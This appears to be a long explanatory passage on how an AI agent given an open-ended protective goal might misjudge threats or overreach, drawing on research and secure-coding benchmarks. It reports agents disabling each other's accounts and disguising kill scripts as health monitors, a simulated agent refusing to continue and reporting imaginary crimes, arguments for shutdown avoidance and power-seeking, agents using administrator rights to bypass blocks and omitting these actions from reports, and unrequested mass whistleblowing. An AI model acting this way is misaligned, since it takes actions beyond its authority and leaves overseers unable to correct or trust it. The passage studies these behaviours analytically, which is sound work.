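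An agent can also dismiss real threats as harmless. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) used a model to decide which alerts from an existing detector a human analyst should see. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from about 33 a day to 3. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it could see part of a real attack, depending on the run. The detector had caught 39 of the 73 attacks, but 12 to 17 of those had no alerts left after the model's filtering, so recall fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

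In these results, how readily an agent treats something as a threat changes with the model, the logs and the answers it is allowed to give. They don't show a fixed bias that a manager could correct by telling every agent to be more or less suspicious. Before relying on an agent, the clinic could test it on a few of the clinic's own past events, including at least one old migration.

### Mistaking other people's work for an attack

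To decide what an event means, an agent often has to guess what somebody else intends. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment, published in August, in which agents guessed badly. Three copies of the same Claude model worked on the same server, and each had to migrate a piece of server software from Python to a different language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

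Each agent saw its finished work disappear and someone else's replace it. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work, and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' programs. One agent running Claude Opus 4.8 planned to pass off such a script as a system health monitor.

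With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, meaning all three agents agreed to a resolution. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or without a settlement. In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left apologies in files or in notes attached to their code, removed what they had planted, and asked for a human to step in.

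The 98% includes some runs in which one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done, so it is higher than the share of runs in which Mythos 5 read the situation correctly from the start. If a clinic's agent locked out the administrator at midnight and apologized at 2 a.m., the clinic would still have lost two hours of the migration.

These agents had only a migration to finish and no protective instruction, so the experiment shows agents misreading intent but doesn't test how "keep it safe" would affect them. Such a goal might make an agent quicker to see an attack, or it might make it investigate more carefully before interfering. The clinic's agent would still face a similar situation, in which someone with valid access makes an unexplained change to a server without knowing that the agent needs to be told.

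An agent can see a crime where nobody has done anything unusual. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business that paid a fee of $2 a day. In one of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, and failed. The business would fail after ten days without paying the fee, but the agent misread this as ten days without sales and announced that it was closing the business. The simulation had no way to do this, so the fee was still charged, and the agent took the charges for a crime.

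The agent then reported "unauthorized" charges to every department it could think of, and addressed a complaint to the FBI about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the simulation prompted it to continue, it refused, saying the matter now belonged to law enforcement. If the business had closed, as the agent believed, a continuing charge would have been suspicious. But the charge was the most regular event in the simulation, so an anomaly detector would have ignored it.

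Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake about a supplier. It checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day with growing threats of legal action and deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, although the goods were in storage for most of that time.

These were early 2025 tests of models that developers have long since replaced, and the agents were running a business rather than guarding anything. Backlund and Petersson note that a person could easily have recovered, for instance by checking the stock again later. On the night of the migration, the clinic's agent can just as easily message the administrator and ask, "Are you moving the database?"

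## How far an agent goes to keep something safe

Suppose the clinic's agent has concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the supplier is stealing appointment records, and must decide how much to do about it. It could lock out the supplier, then everyone else with outside access, then the receptionists. The instruction "Keep the clinic's systems safe" sets no limit on its response. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, an agent with such a goal will tend to gain control over the things it protects and the people who use them. This worry is older than the field of AI safety. Muehlhauser (2012) cites Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which machines whose directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere with every aspect of human life and lobotomize people who resist.

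### From protection to control

The argument starts from Baldwin's point that absolute security is unattainable. Its next premise is that more access and resources reduce the remaining risk. With administrator rights on every machine, the agent could stop an attack sooner, and with more disk space it could keep more backups. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about one small region of space would have a reason to gather resources elsewhere, because it could use them to build stronger defenses. If resources kept getting easier to acquire, it might keep adding safeguards indefinitely, even though each one helped much less than the last. Bostrom adds that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often find it not worth the effort. But if the clinic's agent already has an administrator's password, it can give itself another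 permission with almost no effort. The premise's weak point is that access also creates risk. Anyone who tricks the agent gains whatever access it has, and an agent that reasoned well would take that into account.

The argument also depends on what the manager's sentence leaves out. It leaves out the receptionist who can't log in and the patient who can't book, so nothing in it counts against another restriction, and it includes no stopping point.

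Finally, an agent may treat being switched off or overruled as a threat. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) calls such tendencies drives and says advanced systems will have them "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gives the example of a chess machine. It can't play while it is off, so if its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on. Likewise, if the administrator shuts down the clinic's agent for an update, nobody watches the backups until the agent restarts.

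Bostrom similarly argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because it is less likely to achieve today's goals if it has different ones tomorrow. If the manager replaced "keep the clinic's systems safe" with "just watch the backups", an agent judging by the old instruction would expect the calendar to become less safe. But Bostrom applies this argument only to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. If the agent's final goal is to do what the manager wants, it has no reason to resist the new instruction.

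### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result that covers many possible goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best possible plan. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging how well the agent could do from a given state under many assignments of rewards. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

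A simple case shows why most goals give an agent a reason to stay on. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is "switched off", and each state has a different value. Of all the ways to assign those ten values to the states, exactly one tenth give "switched off" the highest value. In the other nine tenths, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will avoid being switched off.

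Turner and colleagues prove their results only for optimal plans in finite settings, though they expect the main conclusions to generalize. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than arbitrary ones. The same reasoning can also lead to caution. In one of their examples, for most goals it is better not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options. An agent that reasoned this way at the clinic might be reluctant to delete old backups.

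Krakovna and Kramar later extended the theorem to show that an agent with a goal learned in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026). The paper also notes Turner's later argument that trained systems don't optimize reward, which is a reason not to apply theorems about optimal plans directly to them.

The clinic's manager has already chosen the agent's goal, so the number of possible goals matters less than whether switching off the agent would frustrate that one. Switching it off would often frustrate a goal that is never finished, unless the agent understands that keeping the clinic safe includes having a working off switch.

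In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of getting caught, because fairness and other people's welfare also matter. An agent might also want only a modest amount of power, as most people want a salary but not control of the world.

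Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replaced the single "switched off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. The theorem would then imply that most goals favor entering Dreamland, so designers could easily make agents harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states isn't much evidence about whether an agent would avoid shutdown either.

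These are good objections to the claim Thorstad is attacking, that AI agents would permanently disempower humanity. But far milder behavior would harm a clinic. An agent that values many things might never seize control of the building but could still leave the receptionists without passwords for a day.

### How much effort is enough

Suppose the chance of a serious breach this year is p if the agent does nothing and p·e^(−kr) after r units of effort, where k measures how effective the effort is. If k is 0.5, each unit removes about 39% of the remaining risk. If the agent's instructions tell it only to minimize risk and don't count effort as a drawback, it never has a reason to stop, because every extra unit lowers the risk and no amount brings it to zero.

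Suppose a breach causes a loss of L and each unit of effort adds a loss of c. The expected total loss is Lp·e^(−kr) + cr. It is lowest when a little more effort would prevent exactly as much loss as it adds, so kLp·e^(−kr) = c. Solving for r gives the stopping point, r = ln(kLp/c)/k.

If p = 0.1, k = 0.5, L = 100 and c = 1, with money in thousands of dollars, the agent should stop after ln(5)/0.5, or about 3.2 units, and accept the remaining 2% risk.

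| Units of effort | Remaining risk | Expected loss | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 1 | 6.1% | $6,100 | $1,000 | $7,100 |
| 2 | 3.7% | $3,700 | $2,000 | $5,700 |
| 3.2 | 2.0% | $2,000 | $3,200 | $5,200 |
| 6 | 0.5% | $500 | $6,000 | $6,500 |
| 10 | 0.07% | $70 | $10,000 | $10,070 |

With ten units of effort, the clinic's risk of a breach is tiny, but the clinic is very slightly worse off overall than with no protection.

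A higher loss raises the stopping point slowly. If a breach would cost $1 million instead of $100,000, the agent should stop after about 7.8 units. An agent that takes costs into account therefore doesn't need an exact figure for the loss.

The agent does need to know who pays for the effort. Most of the $1,000 per unit might be staff time, such as receptionists waiting for the agent to approve their logins. If the agent weighs costs and benefits correctly but counts only its own computing, at $10 per unit, it will continue for about 12.4 units. The clinic will then pay about $12,400 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000.

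The smooth curve is a simplification, because real precautions come in discrete steps and some, such as giving the agent more access, can increase the risk. But the model does show that an agent with no desire for power can still go too far if its goal counts the benefits of protection and leaves out most of the downsides.

### A fixed target

The manager could set a target instead, such as "Keep the chance of a breach below 1%." In the model, this takes ln(0.1/0.01)/0.5, or about 4.6 units. The agent does more than is worthwhile, but it can stop once it meets the target.

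The agent can't look up the chance of a breach, so it may never be sure that it has met the target. Bostrom imagines an agent whose entire goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it made a mistake, then test them repeatedly. Each test would help less than the last, but the agent would keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action had a higher expected value.

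Suppose the clinic's agent is 90% sure it has met its target, and each check has a 50% chance of catching a failure if there is one. If one check finds nothing wrong, the agent's doubt falls from 10% to about 5%. After five clean checks it is about 0.35%, and after ten about 0.01%. If the agent's only aim is to be as sure as possible, it always has a reason to check again.

Even a small penalty per check would end the repeated checking, because the benefit of another check soon falls below the penalty. The manager could also replace the target with a task that has a clear end, such as the morning test of whether the clinic can restore a backup. The agent may still be uncertain about the backup, but it has to run only one test.

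### What a threat list changes

A closed threat list gives an agent fewer threats to guard against, but it doesn't limit what the agent does about them. The instruction "Protect this file from deletion" names one asset and one threat. The agent might begin by copying the file. It could then stop the receptionists from deleting it, and then the technician. The administrator can delete anything, so the agent might also remove the administrator's rights, and then change the password so that nobody can restore those rights. Each step helps protect the file from deletion, and the instruction doesn't rule out any of them.

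In the model, a shorter list means a smaller p, because the agent is responsible for fewer kinds of breach. If p were 1% instead of 10%, an agent that weighs effort against risk should do nothing, because even the first unit of effort would not be worth the reduction in risk. But an agent that only minimizes risk will keep going for any p above zero. A list makes it start less often and does not limit how far it goes once it starts.

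Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which one of the researchers asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting individual emails, so it suggested some partial solutions. When the researcher kept pressing, it looked for other solutions and raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved the reset and confirmed it when Ash asked, and Ash wiped its own mail setup.

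The local reset cut Ash off from its email but didn't delete the message. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The next day, when the owner asked Ash to post a summary of what had happened, Ash again revealed publicly that the secret existed.

Ash was protecting one password from disclosure, a much more specific goal than "keep everything safe". Few threat lists are narrower. The case therefore counts against the simple view that open-ended goals lead to extreme responses and lists lead to moderate ones. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have asked the researcher to change the password.

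The case is weaker evidence for the argument about control, because Ash gave up access instead of gaining it, and a person urged it on. It also might not have happened if Ash had been able to delete an email. Ash did stop to ask, but it asked the wrong person, and that mistake seems more likely to recur at the clinic. The researcher could decide what happened to the secret, but losing the mail setup required the owner's agreement.

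### When the instruction invites initiative

Some instructions explicitly encourage an agent to go further. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes pre-release tests in which the model had access to a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing, and instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". The model frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

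In one test, the model managed information at a simulated drug company. Its instructions were to act boldly in service of its values and to follow its conscience, even against routine procedures. While looking into a simulated user's simple question, the model found evidence that executives planned to hide serious side effects from regulators. Before the user could intervene, it emailed federal health officials and copied a financial regulator's whistleblower address and a news outlet.

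Anthropic wrote that this kind of intervention might be appropriate in principle but could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. The clinic's agent has incomplete information about the supplier and the administrator. If it is told to "act boldly to protect our patients", it might report the supplier to the police for an export that the contract allows.

The company also looked for surprising high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. A classifier found 58 cases in 414 test conversations with Opus 4, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. An auditing model had steered many of these conversations into difficult situations, so the numbers are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often this happens in ordinary use. Opus 4 also took more initiative in harmless ways. When someone asked it for one specific change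 to some code, it tended to clean up the surrounding code too.

Models differ widely in how readily they report wrongdoing. *Why did my model do that* tested several models in a scenario involving a funding email and a legal file that mentioned surveillance. Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle at a substantial rate, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. The reasons a model gave weren't a reliable guide to its behavior, since removing the ethical content had the largest effect but ethics wasn't the motive the model cited most often. A manager who asks an agent why it contacted the police may therefore get a plausible answer that doesn't help prevent a recurrence.

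Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that AI systems should be able to report wrongdoing if they use an authorized channel and their claims are consistent with reliable evidence. Under this proposal, an agent normally reports to internal compliance staff first, but may go to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter is urgent or the internal channel fails. The researchers designed these rules for reports about the company that makes or deploys an agent, and treat disclosures about its users as a question of when to break confidentiality.

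A small clinic has no compliance department, so an agent there would probably report concerns to the manager. The clinic would need a second contact in case the manager was misusing the records. Without one, an agent that suspected the manager would have to choose between staying silent and going to an outsider.

### Whether agents stop and ask

The usual reply to the argument about control is that language-model agents aren't pure maximizers and have learned a lot about what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and explained why this would be wrong, although the instruction hadn't ruled it out.

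An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do with tools. Shapira and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence, because their agents had tools. The agents could schedule their own tasks and wake up every half hour to continue, but they very rarely did so to pursue a goal on their own. Instead, they readily asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Software faults may explain some of this, since scheduled tasks often failed to run, but the pattern continued after the team fixed its setup.

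Other agents have gone much further to finish a task. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs like summarizing a file, then simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a web page that wouldn't load. Nobody was trying to attack or trick the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%), the agent did something the study classed as unsafe, such as searching through unrelated files, getting around an access block or emailing a stranger. The agents didn't mention about half of these actions in their reports to the user. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same method flagged only one action of comparable severity.

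One agent didn't have permission to read a file. It searched the computer, found a log showing that it could use administrator rights, and used them without asking the user. It printed all the settings of its environment, which included the secret value in the file and an unrelated access key belonging to the research team, and then reported the secret. At the clinic, an agent that couldn't open a backup to test it might look for the administrator's password in the same way.

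Giving models more time to think didn't reduce these actions. Among the OpenAI models tested, newer and larger ones were more likely to take those that require skill, such as getting around a block. Jha and colleagues also cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which lists many harmful and deceptive actions. They say Anthropic loosely describes these as attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means. Anthropic also warns in the card that a more capable model can do greater harm when it dangerously misunderstands a request.

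The results show that agents can exceed their authority just by trying hard to finish an ordinary task, without being pure maximizers. An agent protecting the clinic could do the same, since that is also a task. But the 64.9% isn't an estimate for the clinic, because none of these agents was protecting anything and the researchers had given several of them full access to the computer. The results also don't show agents seeking power for its own sake.

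Whether an agent stops can depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. In a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, Jha and colleagues used a mode that keeps prompting the agent until it reaches the user's goal. One agent was asked to analyze a file that had never existed. When it found that its access to a website was blocked, it stopped and recorded what it had found. After the software prompted it to continue, it found a way around the block and saved the method in its memory for later sessions. It told the user about the workaround but not about the saved instructions.

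The clinic's agent would probably run in a similar loop, because somebody has to prompt it to check the logs. If it messages the administrator about the migration, the next prompt may tell it to continue keeping the clinic safe before the administrator has replied. The manager could avoid this by having the software pause that case until the administrator replies, while the agent continues its other checks.

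## Experiments comparing general reminders with named threats

The clinic's manager could compare the two kinds of instruction by giving each to an agent and comparing the results. The closest published comparison is in secure coding. Suppose the manager asks a coding agent to write a web page where patients book appointments. The request can leave out security. It can add a general reminder such as "follow security best practices", which resembles an open-ended protective goal. Or it can name the weaknesses to avoid, which resembles a threat list. The names usually come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalog of types of software weakness.

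The rest of the task can stay the same, so researchers can attribute a difference in the results to the wording. They score each program with two sets of tests that the agent never sees. Functional tests check whether the page takes bookings, and security tests attack it. A page that did nothing would pass every security test, so the main score is the share of programs that pass both sets.

The prompts that name weaknesses are less restrictive than the clinic's list because they don't tell the agent to ignore all other weaknesses.

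### The same program with three prompts

BaxBench tests models on writing the server side of a web application, the part that stores data and answers requests. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 combinations of programming language and framework. The first of its three prompts doesn't mention security, the second gives the general reminder quoted above, and the third tells the model to avoid the specific weaknesses that the tests will attack. BaxBench calls the third prompt unrealistic, because a developer could rarely know all of these weaknesses in advance, and uses it to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve.

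Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gives the published results for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of correct and secure programs was 56.1% with no reminder, 66.1% with the general one and 68.6% with the weaknesses named. The share that passed the functional tests, whether secure or not, fell from 86.2% to 84.7% and then 80.9%. In numbers of programs, that is:

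| Prompt | Correct and secure | Works but insecure | Doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 220 | 118 | 54 |
| General reminder | 259 | 73 | 60 |
| Weaknesses named | 269 | 48 | 75 |

Naming the weaknesses produced 49 more working, secure programs than giving no reminder, but a general reminder alone produced 39 more. Compared with the general reminder, naming the weaknesses resulted in 25 fewer programs that worked but were insecure and 15 more that didn't work, so the net gain was only 10.

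Whether that is a good trade depends on which failure is worse. The clinic would probably notice a broken booking page on the first morning, but might not notice an insecure one until somebody had stolen the records. If the failure that is harder to notice is worse, the 2.5-point difference in the main score understates the benefit of naming threats.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks. ("Vibe coding" means asking an agent for software in plain language and hardly checking the code.) Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that a human programmer wrote with a security flaw, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again, working in codebases that averaged more than 200,000 lines.

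One experiment tested three prompts on SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet. With a general reminder about security, 57.0% of the programs worked, and 11.8% both worked and were secure. When the prompt listed types of weakness and had the agent choose the relevant ones before coding, the figures were 50.0% and 14.5%. When the prompt named the type of weakness that the task was about, they were 55.4% and 15.1%.

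| Prompt | Correct and secure | Works but insecure | Doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 22 | 84 | 80 |
| Agent chooses the weaknesses | 27 | 66 | 93 |
| True weakness named | 28 | 75 | 83 |

Chance could explain much of a gain of only five or six tasks out of 186. Zhao and colleagues didn't include a prompt without a reminder in this comparison, so the results can't show how much the general reminder helped.

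Even when the prompt named the right weakness, nearly three quarters of the working programs still failed the security tests. Farinha gives two reasons why a model writes insecure code. It may lack the information that the program needs a certain protection, or it may have that information and still fail to provide the protection. Naming a threat can fix only the first problem. With the weaknesses named, 85% of Claude Opus 4.5's working programs on BaxBench were secure, compared with 27% of Claude 4 Sonnet's on SusVibes. The newer model and the smaller programs probably both contributed to the difference.

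In one SusVibes task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords at login in Django, a popular web framework. If an account had no usable password, the agent's version returned an answer immediately. The secure version runs a password check anyway, so that every attempt takes about as long. An attacker could time the responses from the agent's version to work out which usernames exist. On a clinic's booking site, that could reveal who is a patient. The agent's code rejected every wrong password, so testing only whether login worked would not reveal the flaw.

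Models have improved since then. Endor Labs, a software security company, runs a public leaderboard based on SusVibes. In April 2026, *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records in the Agent Security League* (Haynes, 2026) reported the first security score above 20%, though about four in five solutions were still vulnerable. Claude Fable 5.1 later took first place for both function and security, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot*.

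Compagna (2026), in *Recall, Not Reasoning*, found that some of the progress on the leaderboard came from agents recalling fixes that the original projects had published. The leaderboard also compares models rather than prompts, so it can't show whether newer agents benefit more or less from named threats than older ones.

### What a general reminder misses

Stronger models respond well to a general reminder, but not for every type of threat. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the codebase. The instructions describe what the software should do and never mention security.

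Without a reminder, the best of six models, Claude Fable 5, wrote correct and secure code for 25.1% of the tasks. The researchers then added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", and retested four of the models.

| Model | Correct and secure, no reminder | Correct and secure, with reminder | Change in share that works |
|---|---|---|---|
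| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

For three of the models, one sentence raised the main score by about 16 to 22 points and hardly affected how many programs worked. These models must already have been able to avoid many of the weaknesses but hadn't done so. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved, so a manager can't assume that the sentence will help whichever model the clinic uses.

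The improvement was uneven. With the reminder, the three models that responded to it reached about 50% on memory errors, unsafe handling of file paths, and unsafe loading of stored data. Their scores stayed very low on information exposure and server-side request forgery.

**Information exposure** means that a program reveals data to someone who shouldn't have it. The clinic's booking page might send the browser the whole record of a patient's next appointment, including the reason for the visit. The page displays only the date and time, but anyone who inspects the response can read the rest.

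In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses. Suppose the booking page lets patients add a photo by pasting a link, and the clinic's server fetches the picture. An attacker could paste the internal address of the patient database instead. The database rejects requests from outside the clinic, but this one comes from the clinic's own server.

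Without the reminder, the six models almost never avoided either weakness. Only one of 144 attempts (0.7%) at tasks involving information exposure was correct and secure, as were three of 126 (2.4%) at tasks involving request forgery. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each defense requires. A good programmer checks that data fits in its allotted memory whatever the program is for. But nobody can tell from the code which data a response may reveal or which addresses a server may contact, because those are policies, which the instructions didn't state.

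The supplier's copying of the appointment records is the same kind of problem, because being careful doesn't let an agent find out what the clinic has agreed to. Stating the relevant policies would probably help in the coding tasks, but Wu and colleagues didn't test a prompt that stated them.

Security experts also read 20 failed attempts by each model. Kimi-K3 tended to treat the specification as exhaustive and didn't do anything the text didn't ask for. In one task it had to write code that imports settings from an archive. The specification said to read each file as YAML, a common format for settings. Kimi-K3 used the standard YAML reader, which lets a file specify what kinds of object the program creates, so a malicious file can exploit it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted reader that doesn't allow this.

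Kimi-K3's program passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, despite the model's effort. The model had read eleven other files for context, written 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a bug that appeared when an archive was damaged. In other tasks, when its own checks revealed a security problem, it sometimes reasoned that the check was too strict and left the problem unfixed.

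A model with this habit would probably treat the clinic's closed list the same way and ignore the calendar. The experts looked only at failures, so their reading doesn't measure how often Kimi-K3 behaves like this. Kimi-K3 also wasn't one of the four models that received the reminder, and one sentence about security might have been enough to make it choose the restricted reader.

### Choosing which threats to name

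In BaxBench and SusVibes, the people who named the weaknesses knew what the tests would check. A manager doesn't know this, so a more realistic experiment has to include choosing which weaknesses to name.

When Claude 4 Sonnet chose the types of weakness itself in SusVibes, it picked an average of 7.2 per task, although only about 1.1 applied to each task. Only about one in ten of its choices was relevant. Its choices included about 67% of the relevant types for programs that were correct and secure, compared with 56% for those that worked but were insecure.

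The agent's programs were nonetheless about as secure as those it wrote when the prompt named the true weakness. Zhao and colleagues suggest that choosing made the agent think about how the risks applied to its task. However, 13 fewer programs worked than with the general reminder. The researchers suspect that the agent sometimes focused so much on security that it neglected what the feature was supposed to do.

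If thinking about risks is what helps, it might not matter much which ones the prompt names. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. In their method, one language model reads the task and predicts which CWE types are likely to arise. A program adds their descriptions and recommended defenses from the CWE catalog to the prompt, and a second model writes the code. For comparison, the researchers replaced the predicted types with the same number chosen at random.

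Across four small open models and three programming languages, the average share of code judged safe was:

| Prompt | Judged safe |
|---|---|
| General reminder | 33.9% |
| Random weaknesses, with descriptions and defenses | 44.2% |
| Relevant weaknesses, names only | 88.0% |
| Relevant weaknesses, with descriptions and defenses | 91.2% |

Most of the difference came from whether the named threats were relevant. The names alone did nearly as well as the full descriptions, so the models seem to have needed a reminder of which knowledge to use rather than an explanation of it. This suggests that if ransomware is a real risk at the clinic, the word "ransomware" may help the agent almost as much as a paragraph about it.

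These percentages come from a language model the team trained as a judge. The judge matched human labels on 84% of 142 generated programs, so its scores are approximate. The tasks were also unusual because some explicitly asked for an unsafe function. The gap was smaller on CWEval, a benchmark that runs the code instead of using a judge. Given ten attempts at each task, six open models produced at least one correct and secure program for 49.7% of tasks with no reminder, 61.9% with a general reminder and 69.6% with one that named relevant weaknesses.

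Naming threats added less to a general reminder for stronger models. The same team tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on the tasks with the trained judge. The share judged safe was 21.8% with no reminder, 84.3% with a general one and 95.4% with the relevant threats named. The general reminder achieved about 85% of the improvement that naming threats did, and about 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 on BaxBench. Someone with a strong model and no time to write a list would still get most of the benefit from a one-sentence reminder, at least for the kinds of weakness in these benchmarks.

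Xu and colleagues varied the number of weaknesses named in the prompt and got the best results with three to five. Results got steadily worse with longer lists, and with 100 entries, less than 40% of the C++ code was judged safe. The researchers think the relevant entry gets lost among the others. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, but the result is another reason not to paste a whole catalog or a raw STRIDE list into the clinic agent's instructions.

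The models that chose the weaknesses weren't especially accurate either. On CWEval, the best model's first three predictions included the exact type for 58% of the tasks, or 69% when counting types directly above or below the right one in the catalog. A wrong but closely related prediction can still help, since a warning about one kind of injection attack may lead the model writing the code to guard against a similar one. But Xu and colleagues note that confusing two types can also point to the wrong defense.

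A company could instead keep a fixed set of security requirements and pick out those that fit each task. Farinha tested this with requirements from a security manual. A program matches words in the task description to parts of the manual and gives the coding agent the requirements from those parts. Unlike BaxBench's third prompt, this selection doesn't depend on knowing what the tests will check.

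In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 59 short Python programs with the requirements and 59 without.

| Programs out of 59 | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all security tests | 26 (44%) | 46 (78%) |
| Pass all functional tests | 25 (42%) | 20 (34%) |
| Pass both | 12 (20%) | 18 (31%) |

The improvement in security is too large to be chance, but the gain on the combined score could be. In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 28 BaxBench applications in one framework. It produced 17 correct and secure programs with no reminder, 18 with the selected requirements and 23 with the tested weaknesses named. Among the programs that worked, 65% were secure with no reminder, 86% with the requirements and 85% with the weaknesses named. The requirements therefore made working programs about as secure as advance knowledge of the tests did, but only 21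 programs worked, compared with 27 when the weaknesses were named. In two more runs, an agent wrote the applications, and the requirements led to slightly fewer correct and secure programs than no reminder.

In the second experiment, six applications worked only when the agents weren't given the requirements. With the requirements, four of the six failed because the code was stricter than the task demanded. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test logged in with "pass1". Another rejected a request because it contained a field that the specification didn't list. Farinha argues that some of these tests are at fault, since good security practice would also rule out "pass1". When the agents' programs were rerun with more realistic passwords and similar values, those written with the requirements did slightly better than those written without them in one framework and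 equally well in the other. But Farinha chose those values after seeing the results.

The requirements also missed a type of threat, which is one way threats get past any list. For one application, the program supplied 41 requirements, and none concerned search patterns that take a very long time on certain inputs. An attacker can send such an input to tie up the server. The version written with the requirements failed that attack, as did the version written with no reminder. The version whose prompt named the weakness passed.

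On the other hand, the requirements led to protections that the tests did not measure. Sixteen of the 28 programs limited how fast a visitor could send requests, and 25 limited how much a visitor could type. When the prompt named the tested weaknesses, no programs limited request speed and nine limited input length. A prompt that names only a few threats may therefore get good protection against those and little against anything else. Farinha counted only whether each protection was present, not whether it worked.

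These results all come from small experiments with one attempt per task, and Farinha built the tool and wrote the manual. The security results are consistent with those of Xu and colleagues, who also found that relevant guidance helped without knowledge of the tests.

### What coding tests leave out

These studies measure whether an agent recognizes a threat and guards against it, but not whether it overreaches, because an agent writing a program has no administrator to lock out or migration to interrupt. The nearest equivalent is a program that turns away legitimate users. Five of the 28 programs written with Farinha's requirements locked an account after repeated failed logins, while none written with the other two prompts did. At the clinic, this would stop some thieves but would also occasionally lock out a receptionist who had forgotten a password.

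The functional score captures such harm only if a test checks for it. It also gives a broken calculation and a locked-out user the same weight. A high score on prompts that name threats therefore can't show that a threat list would prevent excessive responses, such as Ash wiping its own mail setup to protect one password.

There is less evidence about prompts for agents that act. In *Agent-SafetyBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases in simulated environments, and none scored above 60% for safety. They also tried a short safety prompt and a more detailed one, and concluded that prompts alone may not be enough. However, their tests concern whether an agent's own actions are safe rather than how well it protects something from others.

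An older study, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), compared specific and general principles in training rather than in instructions. Chatbots were trained using feedback from a model that judged answers against either specific principles, such as not expressing a desire for power, or a single general one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned to avoid many specific kinds of bad answer from the general principle alone, but detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms. The coding studies found something similar years later with far more capable models, though neither result concerns an agent that can cut a connection.

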